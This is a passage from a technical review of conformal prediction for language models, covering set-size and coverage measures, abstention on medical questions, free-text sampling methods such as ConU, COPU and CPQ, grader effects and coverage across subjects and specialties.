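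Three of the questions have a prediction set of one answer at $\alpha = 0.2$, but the new measure gives them different values. It distinguishes the fourth question, where the model is close to guessing, from the first, where the model is nearly certain. It still rates the fourth as slightly less uncertain than the third, because filling the empty sets hides how poorly all four options fit. Chau and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information and suggest reporting the largest p-value separately.

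On the last question, the model assigns a probability of 0.81 to a wrong answer, so it appears fairly certain by both measures. Any measure computed from these probabilities alone would have the same value if that answer were right.

Chau and colleagues discarded between 0% and 90% of the images, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over this range. They used four image collections with at least 100 classes each and repeated the test on ten random splits. The table gives their results with the LAC score.

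| Measure of uncertainty | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set size, 90% target | 86.1% | 91.4% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Set size, 95% target | 86.1% | 94.6% | 84.1% | 86.5% |
| Set size, 99% target | 84.5% | 96.0% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| Entropy | 87.3% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Top probability | 87.3% | 96.7% | 85.3% | 86.9% |
| Average log size | 87.3% | 97.8% | 85.1% | 88.1% |

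Average log size beats set size at every target on all four collections, and its lead over the best target is 0.9 to 1.9 points. Top probability, which needs no calibration questions, also beats set size on three of the four. The best target for set size differs between collections, and a user wouldn't know it in advance.

The advantage over the plain probabilities is less certain. Average log size does clearly better on Caltech-101 and ImageNetV2, about as well as entropy on CIFAR-100, and slightly worse than top probability on Tiny ImageNet. When Chau and colleagues replaced LAC with APS or either of two APS variants, top probability beat all their conformal summaries in all seven settings.

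Set size performs worst when a model is very accurate. In another experiment, Chau and colleagues used a classifier trained on ten classes to test how well each measure distinguished ordinary images from images of a different kind. At a 90% target, set size scored 50.0%, the same as a coin toss, in all four comparisons in their main results. The score did not vary between splits, as one would expect if every set had one option. At a 99% target, set size scored between 57% and 95%.

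A similar failure is likely for a language model whose accuracy is above the coverage target. It is unknown how much average log size would help in that case. With four options instead of hundreds, the top probability already contains much of the information in the p-values.

### Medical questions with missing information

A more demanding use of set size is to detect questions that a model should not answer at all. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, studied this with about 1,000 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They prepared four versions of each question:

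- the original;
- the original with an extra option to abstain;
- a version from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed the most important detail;
- a version with the detail removed and the abstain option added.

The calibration set was 30% of the questions, and the coverage target was 90%. The table shows accuracy and average LAC set size for four of the models on AMBOSS, answering without solved examples or step-by-step reasoning.

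| Model | Original | Abstain option added | Detail removed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.4%, 2.41 | 74.4%, 2.72 | 60.1%, 3.28 | 59.6%, 4.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9%, 3.25 | 55.7%, 3.61 | 45.4%, 3.69 | 45.3%, 4.37 |
| Phi-4 | 55.0%, 3.31 | 55.3%, 4.24 | 44.6%, 3.93 | 43.7%, 5.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4%, 3.85 | 34.3%, 5.29 | 35.9%, 4.50 | 24.7%, 5.59 |

Machcha and colleagues conclude that an abstain option raises a model's uncertainty far more than missing information does. Adding the option enlarges Phi-4's prediction sets by 0.93 options but barely changes its accuracy, which seems to be a clear case of set size revealing something that accuracy does not.

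But the abstain option could account for all of this increase by entering the sets itself, like the two options that Ye and colleagues added to their questions. Counting only the medical options in each set would show how much of the increase remains without it. The conclusion also doesn't hold for every model. For GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the detail enlarges the sets more than adding the abstain option does.

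Removing a detail is a fairer test because the number of options stays the same. All four models produce larger sets without the detail, as they should. Their accuracy also falls by about 10 to 16 points, so in this case the problem also shows up in accuracy.

Some of the other results suggest measurement errors. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B is 17.3% accurate on the original AMBOSS questions, with an average set size of exactly 1.00. Sets of one can't contain the right answer much more often than the model's first choice is right, so coverage would be about 17% instead of 90%. Judged by set size alone, this would be the most certain model in the study. The tables don't list coverage, which would have exposed the fault.

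The opposite happens with GPT-4o. When the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, its LAC sets average 5.71 options, apparently every option, although its accuracy is 67%. OpenAI's interface returns probabilities only for the most likely tokens. If the right option is missing from that list, or has a probability near zero, on more than 10% of the calibration questions, the threshold admits every option. This would explain the result, but Machcha and colleagues don't test this explanation.

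They also report that larger sets correlate with lower accuracy and more frequent abstention. These correlations are between averages across models and versions of the test, so they don't establish that a model should decline a particular question with a large set.

In a small check that comes closer to single questions, human reviewers examined 50 questions answered by Qwen models. They judged that abstaining was appropriate for 38 of the 49 questions with a detail removed. The models abstained on only five of those 38, and on two others that the reviewers thought could be answered. An abstain option alone is evidently not enough to make the models abstain when they should. Comparing the prediction sets for the 38 questions with those for the other 11 would test whether set size is a better signal of when to abstain.

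### Abstaining, asking again and showing the set to a person

The simplest way to use a set is to accept the model's answer only when the set has one option. Kumar and colleagues suggest this kind of filter for disease screening, with a person reviewing the uncertain cases. With LAC sets, InternLM-7B would be right on 80% of the MMLU answers accepted this way, compared with 48% of all its answers.

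The error rate among accepted answers can exceed the rate that the coverage target allows across all questions. If sets miss the right answer on a share $\alpha$ of all questions, and a share $r$ of questions have sets of one, up to $\alpha/r$ of the accepted answers could be wrong. At a 90% target with 40% of answers accepted, that is 25%. A user who wants at most 10% errors among accepted answers should use labelled questions to choose a threshold for that error rate. Top probability is easier to use for this than set size, because a threshold on it can accept almost any share of questions.

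One can also ask the model again with only the options in the set. Vishwakarma and colleagues call this conformal revision of questions, or CROQ. It can help because a model often does better with fewer options, as Llama-3 8B did in their tests on MMLU.

Removing options this way does little direct harm, because it removes the right answer only from questions the model had already got wrong. Every non-empty LAC set contains the model's first choice, so if that choice was right, it is still available in the second round. Accuracy therefore rises if the second round corrects more answers than it makes wrong, and it can't exceed the coverage of the sets.

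Vishwakarma and colleagues report that CROQ improved accuracy overall, and more so with their learned score, which produces smaller sets. The method changes nothing when a set contains all the options, and a set with only one option leaves no choice to make. It helps most on questions with many options, some of which the model can reliably rule out. It also runs the model twice, so a fair comparison would give the ordinary method two runs as well.

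The third use is to show the set to a person who makes the final decision. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the conditions that fit the symptoms. In a preregistered randomised trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets. Both kinds of set had the same coverage guarantee, so the benefit probably came from conformal sets being short on easy questions and long on hard ones.

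That benefit depends on the sets varying in size and excluding some options. LLaMA-13B's sets for formal logic averaged 3.7 of four options, which would hardly help anyone choose. Very small sets carry a different risk, because a person who sees a single option may accept it without checking, and for InternLM-7B under LAC that option would be wrong one time in five.

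## How are the measures taken for free-text answers and models that hide their probabilities?

The procedures described so far start from a probability for every answer option. Many commercial models return only text, and free-text questions have no fixed list of options. In both cases, researchers ask the model the same question many times and use the answers it gives.

### Multiple choice through a text-only interface

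If a model chooses B in 35 of 50 runs, the evaluator can estimate B's probability as 0.70 and build the prediction set as before. In 2024, Ye and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with 50 samples per question and found average set sizes of 1.65 and 3.05. They also checked the sampling method on Qwen-72B, an open model, and the average set size was 2.43 with sampling and 2.33 with logits. This 0.10 difference is small compared with the 1.40 gap between the two GPT models, but they checked only one model, so the error for others could be different.

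Sampling is least accurate for improbable options, and at a high coverage target those options determine the threshold. An option with a true probability of 0.02 has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of 50 samples ($0.98^{50}$). If the correct option is missing from the samples on more than 10% of the calibration questions, every prediction set at a 90% target contains every option.

A model that gives nearly the same answer in every run produces full prediction sets, which contain every option, as soon as its accuracy drops below 90%. Suppose the model is right on 85% of questions and never varies. The right option then has a frequency of zero on 15% of the calibration questions, so all the model's sets are full. The logits might still have ranked the right option second on those questions, but the samples don't show that ranking.

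When a model writes out its working before answering, fifty samples contain fifty separate chains of reasoning. The answer frequencies then reflect how often different chains lead to different answers, which the probability of a single final letter doesn't measure. But the evaluator has to generate fifty full responses per question.

### From sampled answers to a prediction set

With free-text answers, the candidates also have to come from the samples. Suppose an evaluator samples ten answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" A typical procedure has five steps.

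1. Sample the answers. Six amount to Canberra, in various wordings, three to Sydney and one to Melbourne.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning, which gives three groups here.
3. Score each group, for instance by one minus its share of the samples. The scores are 0.4 for Canberra, 0.7 for Sydney and 0.9 for Melbourne.
4. Set the threshold. On each calibration question, find the group that matches the reference answer and record its score, then take the usual position in the sorted list. With a threshold of 0.75, the set for this question is {Canberra, Sydney}.
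5. On the test questions, have a person or a program judge whether any answer in the set is right. The share of questions that pass is the empirical coverage.

In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024) sample 20 answers, group them by meaning, and score each group by the total probability the model gives to its answers. Their prediction sets contain one answer from each accepted group. An earlier method grouped two answers only if each implied the other, which separates "Paris" from a longer answer that calls Paris the capital city of France and adds a sentence about its history. Kaur and colleagues instead accept an implication in either direction and average it over all the answers already in the group.

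In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) calibrate a rule for when to stop sampling answers, instead of fixing the number of samples. Answers are added to the set until there is enough confidence that at least one is acceptable, so question difficulty affects both the number of answers returned and the computing time. A second calibrated rule rejects low-quality answers along the way. The method can also identify phrases or sentences within the answers that are correct on their own, with a separate guarantee.

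In *ConU*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) use a fixed number of sampled answers per question and need no probabilities from the model. An answer scores lower the more often its meaning occurs among the samples and the better it agrees with the other answers. They set a threshold from the scores of right answers to the calibration questions, and include a test answer in the set if its score is no higher than that threshold. *ConU* reports tests of seven models on four collections of free-text questions, in which the miss rate stayed within the tolerated limit even when that limit was 5% or 1%.

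A 99% coverage rate under ConU would apply only to free-text questions whose sampled answers include a correct one. ConU's guarantee requires a correct answer among the samples for every calibration question and assumes one for every test question.

### The coverage ceiling

If none of the sampled answers is right, no threshold can produce a set that contains a right answer. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples. Then

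$$\text{coverage} = \pi \times P(\text{right answer in the set} \mid \text{right answer among the samples}) \le \pi .$$

A 90% coverage target cannot be met when $\pi$ is below 90%, however many calibration questions there are. In one test with 20 samples per question on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, coverage ranged from 76.5% to 88.9%, below the 90% target.

A shortfall like this could have other causes, such as a difference between the calibration and test questions. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) recorded $\pi$ and coverage on the same test questions, so the two can be compared. For each question, a model wrote five rewordings and answered each one ten times. Azizi grouped the 50 answers by meaning and aimed for 90% coverage. The table shows results for six of the 18 combinations of model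 and question set.

| Questions | Model | Right answer among the samples | Coverage | Set size (groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma-4-E4B | 67.8% | 67.8% | 1.74 |
| PopQA | Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| PopQA | Ministral-3-8B | 48.7% | 48.7% | 3.57 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma-4-E4B | 20.7% | 20.7% | 1.66 |

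Coverage equals $\pi$ in 16 of the 18 combinations. Both exceptions come from AmbigInst, a dataset of ambiguous instructions on which the models usually produced a matching answer. Coverage equals $\pi$ in the other combinations because a calibration question with no right sample gets the worst possible score, and when many questions have that score, the threshold becomes so lenient that the prediction sets contain nearly every sampled answer.

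Coverage is therefore informative about a model here, unlike in multiple choice. On the 150 SimpleQA test questions, coverage was 36.7% for Qwen3-8B and 20.7% for Gemma-4-E4B, which reflects a difference in how often the models can produce the right answer at all. But an evaluator could get the same figures without calibration by counting the questions on which at least one of the 50 samples was right.

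Set size becomes misleading once a set includes every sampled group, because it is then just the number of different answers the model gave. A model that repeats the same wrong answer gets a set of one. Qwen3-8B's sets are slightly smaller on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA, although they contain a right answer less than half as often.

Taking more samples raises the maximum achievable coverage, but only on questions the model sometimes answers correctly. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, the chance of at least one right answer in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.05$, this is 64% for 20 samples and 92% for 50. With $p = 0.001$, it is only 5% for 50. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, found diminishing returns from additional samples in their experiments.

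Larger models are somewhat more likely to produce a right answer in the same number of samples. In Azizi's tests, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B. On SimpleQA, though, the larger model reached only 36.6%, about the same as the smaller one. All these models are small by 2026 standards, and the share could be much higher for a frontier model on the same questions.

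### Adding the true answer

*COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) removes the ceiling by adding the true answer to the candidates whenever the model hasn't produced it. It then runs each candidate back through the model, multiplies the probabilities of the candidate's word-pieces, normalises the results across candidates and applies the LAC score. The method requires access to the model's probabilities.

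In tests of six open models on four datasets at a 90% target, coverage ranged from 87% to 97%. LofreeCP, an older method, scores answers mainly by their frequency. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, its coverage stayed between 64% and 65% as the target rose from 68% to 75%, while COPU's coverage rose with the target.

However, COPU adds the true answer to the candidate answers for test questions as well as calibration questions. Users don't have the true answer, so the reported coverage measures how often it would pass the threshold if it were supplied, not the coverage they would get. This could help an evaluator study a model's probabilities, but it doesn't show that the model can find the answer.

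COPU's set sizes are also hard to interpret. Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B have the same average set size on three datasets, including 1.02 on TriviaQA, and differ by 0.01 on the fourth, although their accuracies in the multiple-choice benchmark of Ye and colleagues were 64% and 25%. Both models have about 90% coverage on TriviaQA. In Azizi's tests, newer models with similar parameter counts produced a right answer at least once in 50 samples on only 68% to 81% of TriviaQA questions, so the answers COPU adds probably account for much of its coverage. This comparison is rough because the questions and graders differ.

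COPU's normalisation may contribute to such results because it applies the softmax function to probabilities instead of logits. A long answer has a probability close to zero, and $e^0 = 1$, so several long candidates get nearly equal values. Two such candidates get about 0.5 each, and six get about 0.17 each. A single cut-off of 0.3 would then include both candidates on the two-candidate question and none on the six-candidate question, where the model's answers vary more. This follows from the published formula, but it is unknown how often it happened in the experiments.

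### Choosing a target that the samples can reach

Li and colleagues accept the ceiling and calculate the lowest miss rate that the samples allow. If $f$ of the $n$ calibration questions have no right answer among their samples, their minimum risk level is

$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{f}{n+1} .$$

For a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$ above this level, the method finds the strictest threshold at which the number of calibration misses plus one, divided by $n+1$, is at most $\alpha$. Average coverage over all new questions, including those where none of the sampled answers is correct, is then at least $1-\alpha$.

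With 100 calibration questions and 15 failures, the minimum is 15/101, or 14.9%, but the extra miss in the threshold rule raises the smallest usable $\alpha$ to 16/101, or 15.8%. This gap shrinks as the calibration set grows. Because the minimum is estimated from one batch of questions, a target set right at the limit can still fall short on new questions.

Li and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets, including medical and financial questions. They took 20 samples per question and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Coverage usually fell short of targets stricter than the minimum risk level allows, and stayed close to or above the other targets. The minimum risk level is also useful to evaluators on its own, because it measures how often the model fails to produce a right answer in 20 attempts.

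### Restricting the guarantee to some questions

Azizi keeps the 90% target but applies it only to questions with a right answer among the samples. If the evaluator calibrates only on such questions, coverage on new questions of that kind is at least 90%. ConU relies on the same condition implicitly. The user still can't tell whether the guarantee covers a new question, because checking whether a right answer is among the samples requires knowing the right answer.

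A second guarantee avoids this problem by using a classifier that predicts, from the wording of the question, whether the model will produce a right answer. Let $\rho$ be the share of questions in the predicted group for which it doesn't. Calibrating on the predicted group gives

$$1-\alpha-\rho \;\le\; \text{coverage in the predicted group} \;\le\; 1-\rho .$$

If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the classifier is wrong on 20% of the questions it selects, coverage in that group lies between 70% and 80%. The guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy, and estimating $\rho$ requires labelled questions.

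Over 78 evaluations with a learned classifier, average coverage was 74% in the predicted group and 65% on all questions. The improvement comes from leaving out hard questions, and 74% is still well below the 90% target. The classifiers were only moderately accurate. Given one question with a correct sample and one without, they would rank the pair correctly about 67% of the time.

Whether any of the sampled answers is correct depends on the question as well as the model. A classifier trained on one model's results ranked pairs correctly 78% of the time for another model, compared with 80% for the first. Azizi used the same questions for training and testing in this comparison, so it provides little evidence about new subjects.

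### Allowing for an answer that the model didn't give

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, by Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, adds a candidate called "Everything Else" that stands for every answer outside the samples. A set with this label counts as covering the right answer, whatever it is, so any coverage target is attainable and the guarantee holds for all questions. However, such a set puts no limit on what the answer might be.

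The method decides when to include the label by estimating the probability that the right answer is still unseen. It uses the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of answers that appeared exactly once by the number of samples. In the example about Australia, only Melbourne appeared once in ten samples, so the estimate is 0.1. The label's score is 2 minus this estimate, or 1.9, while sampled answers score at most 1. The method therefore adds the label to a set only after it has added every sampled answer.

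The method, CPQ, also sets how many samples to take. It uses the number of answers seen exactly twice to estimate the benefit of another sample, and stops sampling when that benefit is small. Easy questions therefore use less of the computing budget than hard ones.

Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with Conformal Language Modeling (CLM) and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, at the same average number of samples. They added the label to CLM and SCOPE-Gen, which weren't designed for it. The last column below is the reported coverage minus the share of sets with the label. It gives the share of questions whose set contains a right answer but not the label.

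| Task and target | Method | Reported coverage | Sets with the label | Right answer, no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes, 60% | CLM | 58% | 40% | 18% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 68% | 38% | 30% |
| | CPQ | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| School mathematics, 95% | CLM | 93% | 70% | 23% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 93% | 61% | 32% |
| | CPQ | 95% | 16% | 79% |
| Dates, 70% | CLM | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 78% | 51% | 27% |
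| | CPQ | 71% | 25% | 46% |

On the mathematics problems, the three methods have almost the same reported coverage, but CPQ gives a usable set with the right answer more than twice as often as either of the others. Coverage that counts the label can't be compared with ordinary coverage unless the evaluator also reports how often the label occurs.

CPQ works poorly when a model repeats its mistakes. If all ten samples are the same wrong answer, no answer appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of an unseen answer is zero. Azizi found that the estimate was only slightly better than guessing at identifying questions with no correct sample. Given one question with a correct sample and one without, it ranked them correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

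In the same tests, with 50 samples per question and a 90% target, CPQ's calibration step added the label to 85% of the sets. The right answer was actually missing in 38% of those cases. Azizi's own detector used the label on 46% of questions and was right 57% of the time. These tests left out CPQ's rule for choosing the number of samples, so they don't measure the whole method.

The guarantees therefore concern different events and different questions.

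| Method | What the set should contain | Where the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| ConU | a right sampled answer | questions with a right answer among the samples |
| COPU | the true answer, added if necessary | tests in which the evaluator knows the answer |
| Li and colleagues | a right sampled answer | all questions, if the target is within reach |
| Azizi, with the classifier | a right sampled answer, at a rate reduced by classifier errors | questions that the classifier selects |
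| CPQ | a right sampled answer or "Everything Else" | all questions |

The method of Li and colleagues gives the most direct measure of how often a model's sets contain a usable right answer. CPQ is more suitable when the user can act on a warning that the answer may be missing, for example by looking it up.

### What the set size counts

Average set size counts distinct options in multiple choice, whereas in free text it may count samples, several of which can give the same answer. In the example, the set {Canberra, Sydney} has size two if meanings are counted and nine if samples are counted, since it includes nine of the ten samples.

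In the most extreme case, *TECP*, Xu and Lu (2025) sample ten answers to each question and score each answer by summing the model's entropy at every token. Before calibrating, they drop every question that has no correct sampled answer. The table shows some of their average set sizes on TriviaQA.

| Model | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.00 | 5.00 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.01 | 4.97 | 1.00 |
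| Vicuna-13B | 9.00 | 4.97 | 1.02 |

For all six models on both datasets, the sets at $\alpha = 0.1$ contain an average of 8.95 to 9.02 of the ten samples. This size may simply follow from the choice of $\alpha$. The method pools the scores of right samples and puts the threshold at their 90th percentile. If right and wrong samples have similar scores, or nearly all samples are right, about nine in ten samples fall below that threshold for any model. Xu and Lu instead describe their sets as compact and take the similarity between models as a sign that conformal prediction works for any model.

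These sizes can't rank models, because a model with one billion parameters and one with 13 billion get the same set size. Coverage also exceeds its target, mostly falling between 94% and 100%, because a set counts as covering the answer if it contains just one of several right samples. With 20 samples, the same rule would presumably give an average size of about 18 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

Merging answers with the same meaning makes set size easier to interpret. Li and colleagues merge answers within a set if their similarity score is above 0.9, which reduced set size in all their tests without affecting the threshold. Set size still depends on the merging rule. Under the strict rule that Kaur and colleagues replaced, the short and long answers about Paris would count as two candidates.

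The number of samples affects set size even after merging, because more samples can add rare answers. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues compare different numbers of samples, they divide the set size by the number of unique samples. This makes the figures more comparable, but it gives a share of the candidates rather than a number of answers to check. A set size for free text is meaningful only alongside the number of samples, the merging rule and the coverage.

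### Who decides whether an answer is right

Free-text answers need a grader, unlike multiple-choice answers, which can be checked against a key. Kaur and colleagues graded the same models in three ways on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a collection of questions asked in conversation. The table shows the share of answers each grader accepted.

| Model and questions | GPT-4's rating | Word overlap with the reference | Entailment model |
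|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, CoQA | 73.2% | 72.8% | 63.7% |
| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 73.4% | 44.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 67.0% | 64.6% | 63.3% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 60.7% | 42.3% | 33.9% |

On CoQA, the two models are equally accurate according to GPT-4, but more than 50 points apart according to the entailment model, which checks whether an answer implies the reference. This is probably because this version of Mistral-7B is instruction-tuned and the Llama model isn't. Tuned models tend to answer in full sentences, which share a smaller proportion of their words with a short reference.

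The judgements behind these accuracy figures also determine the coverage ceiling and the threshold. A strict grader marks answers correct on fewer questions, which lowers the ceiling. When Li and colleagues raised the similarity required for a match from 0.5 to 0.7, the change generally led to larger sets and a higher minimum risk level.

A lenient grader has the opposite effect, and the effect grows with the number of samples. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers. If a model gives 20 different wrong answers to a question and the grader's errors are independent, there is an 18% chance ($1-0.99^{20}$) that the grader accepts at least one, and the question is then counted as having a right answer among the samples. In practice the errors aren't independent, and most models give fewer distinct answers, but the ceiling can still come out too high.

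Conformal prediction doesn't correct for such errors, because its guarantee concerns what the grader accepts. If a grader accepts an answer in 90% of the sets and 5% of those acceptances are wrong, true coverage is 85.5%. People can detect this only by checking a sample of the accepted answers as well as the rejected ones. Azizi used a language model to re-examine answers that the automatic matching had rejected, but didn't validate all the accepted matches, so some of the ceilings in his tests may still be too high.

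## Does coverage hold for new subjects and for every group of questions?

A model can have 90% coverage on a benchmark and much lower coverage on the questions a particular user asks. One possible reason is that the user's questions differ from the calibration questions, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to them. Another is that the 90% is an average over groups of questions with very different coverage, and the user's questions come mostly from a group with low coverage.

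### An average of 98% and 82%

Suppose a model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated on a four-option test where half the questions are easy for it and half are hard. It gives one option a probability of 0.98 on every easy question, and gives the four options probabilities of 0.42, 0.40, 0.09 and 0.09 on every hard question.

With the LAC score and a 90% target, the prediction set contains the top option for an easy question and the top two for a hard one. Coverage is 98% on the easy questions and 82% on the hard ones, which averages to 90%, and the average set size is 1.5. Out of 1,000 questions, the sets omit the right answer for 10 easy questions and 90 hard ones.

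The guarantee holds here, but for a user who asks only hard questions, the prediction sets miss the correct answer 18% of the time instead of 10%. If four in five of a user's questions are hard, coverage is 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 82% = 85.2%.

LAC under-covers the hard questions because it applies one cut-off to all questions. The third option on a hard question has a probability of only 0.09, and LAC leaves it out because average coverage reaches 90% without it.

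APS with its random draw would give 90% coverage on both halves, with average set sizes of 0.92 on the easy questions and 2.89 on the hard ones. The overall average size would rise from 1.50 to 1.90. This equal coverage depends on the model's probabilities being right, which is not guaranteed.

### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

A threshold set on an easy subject is usually too strict for a hard one. Kumar and colleagues set LLaMA-13B's threshold on each of their 16 MMLU subjects in turn and measured coverage on the others. With a 90% target, calibrating on high-school computer science and testing on business ethics gave about 83% coverage. Business ethics was slightly harder for the model. Its prediction sets averaged 3.4 answers when the threshold was set on business ethics itself, compared with 3.2 for computer science under its own threshold. Coverage was closer to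 90% when the two subjects were similar, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

The 83% figure is weak evidence by itself. Each of the two subjects has only 100 questions, so measured coverage would have a standard deviation of about four points even if the subjects were equally hard. With 240 ordered pairs of subjects, a few pairs would fall this low by chance.

In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drop in coverage on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options. They sampled 50 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B and scored each option by how often the model chose it. In the worst subject, the samples contained no right answer on about 27% of questions, so the researchers allowed a miss rate of 28%, which set the coverage target at 72%. When they calibrated on psychology, coverage was below the target on most of the 13 other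 subjects and fell to 17% on mathematics.

Many of these misses were probably empty sets, because Wang and colleagues report that sets calibrated on psychology averaged fewer than one option on other subjects. The model's samples presumably agreed less often on mathematics, so few options appeared often enough to pass the cut-off set on psychology. A user would then often get no answer, which is less dangerous than a confident wrong answer.

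### Refusing unfamiliar questions

SConU, short for selective conformal uncertainty, tries to restore coverage by refusing questions on which the model is unusually uncertain. It computes the entropy $u$ of the model's answers to the new question and compares it with the entropies $u_1, \dots, u_n$ on the calibration questions:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : u_i \ge u\}}{n+1} .$$

A small $p$ means that few calibration questions had answers as uncertain as these. Wang and colleagues refuse a question when $p$ falls below the tolerated miss rate. After this filtering, the miss rate on mathematics fell from 83% to 15%.

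That 15% miss rate applies only to the questions that passed the filter, and few can have passed. The filter doesn't change the threshold or the prediction sets. If both miss rates come from the same scores, the sets contained the right answer for 17% of all the mathematics questions before filtering. Coverage was 85% among the questions that passed, so they made up at most 0.17/0.85 = 20% of the total.

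With a limit of 0.28, it also rejects about 28% of new questions even when they come from the same source as the calibration questions.

A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question in the formula only if that question's prediction set contains the right answer. This lowers $p$, so SConU-Pro refuses at least as many questions. Its refusal rate on familiar questions can exceed 28%, although the paper presents it as a valid test at the 28% level. With psychology or biology as the calibration subject, every prediction set for the questions it did not refuse had one option, and most miss rates were zero. The method apparently kept only questions that the model answered correctly and with near certainty.

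The filter also can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because the entropy of 50 identical answers is zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two questions can have equal uncertainty even when nearly all the answers are right for one and wrong for the other.

### A score from the model's internal layers

Another approach is to look for a score that stays informative when the subject changes. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang et al., 2026) uses a score that comes half from the model's internal layers and half from answer frequency. Wang and colleagues compared it with SConU-Pro on MMLU-Pro, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for five open models.

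| Model | Coverage, SConU-Pro | Set size, SConU-Pro | Coverage, layer-based score | Set size, layer-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 2.31 | 87.2% | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5% | 2.18 | 88.0% | 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.4% | 2.03 | 89.0% | 1.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 2.10 | 88.6% | 1.74 |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.2% | 2.24 | 87.7% | 1.87 |

The layer-based score raised average coverage from 85.6% to 88.1% and reduced average set size from 2.17 to 1.80. Smaller sets usually have lower coverage, so improving both suggests that the score ranks the options better. Set size fell most in cases involving mathematics, physics, chemistry or engineering.

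The paper doesn't state the coverage target for this comparison, so readers can't tell from the table whether either method reached it. The averages may also be based on different questions, because SConU-Pro rejects some and the published layer-based procedure has no such step. The paper claims no guarantee for new subjects and describes the improvement as an empirical result. The method also needs access to the model's internal layers, so it can't be used with models available only through a text interface.

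### Coverage by specialty and question type

The evidence on groups within one test is less clear. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) measured coverage against a 90% target on 870 medical questions, 145 from each of six specialties. They used 320 calibration questions per specialty and reported one threshold for each model. For every question, they sampled 20 answers, shuffling the four options each time, and scored each option by how often it was chosen.

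| Model | Coverage | Set size | Lowest and highest specialty | Lowest and highest question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 | 83.3%, 89.7% | 80.0%, 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 | 91.0%, 96.6% | 90.6%, 95.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 | 86.2%, 92.4% | 86.7%, 94.3% |

Testoni and Calixto conclude, partly from other measures of uncertainty, that reliability depends on the specialty and the type of question. The coverage figures are weak evidence for this. With 145 questions per specialty, each coverage figure has a standard deviation of two to three points. Even if all six specialties had the same true coverage, the gap between the lowest and the highest would typically be five to seven points. The observed gaps are 5.5 to 6.5 points.

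The differences between question types are even less certain. Llama's 80.0% coverage is for questions that ask for a definition, and the published percentages imply that there were only 15 of these. Llama therefore missed three of them, and OpenBioLLM, with 86.7% coverage, missed two.

Llama's overall shortfall is harder to explain by chance. If the calibration questions were pooled, coverage under a correct procedure would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and Llama's 85.5% is more than three standard deviations below the target. The calibration questions come from the validation part of the dataset, so they may have been easier for this model than the test questions. DeepSeek's excess coverage could come from tied scores, since 20 samples allow only 21 different scores.

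These results don't show that coverage is equal across specialties, because a true gap of three points would be hard to detect with 145 questions per specialty. Each specialty would need about 400 questions to reduce the standard deviation from test noise alone to 1.5 points.

### Coverage by set size

Size-stratified coverage is the coverage among questions whose sets have the same number of options:

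$$\text{coverage at size } k = \frac{\#\{j : |C(X_j)| = k \text{ and } Y_j \in C(X_j)\}}{\#\{j : |C(X_j)| = k\}} .$$

Measuring coverage separately for each set size is useful because a user can see the size of a set but usually doesn't know how hard the question is. In the opening example, coverage is 98% for sets of one and 82% for sets of two, a difference that can't be seen in the average.

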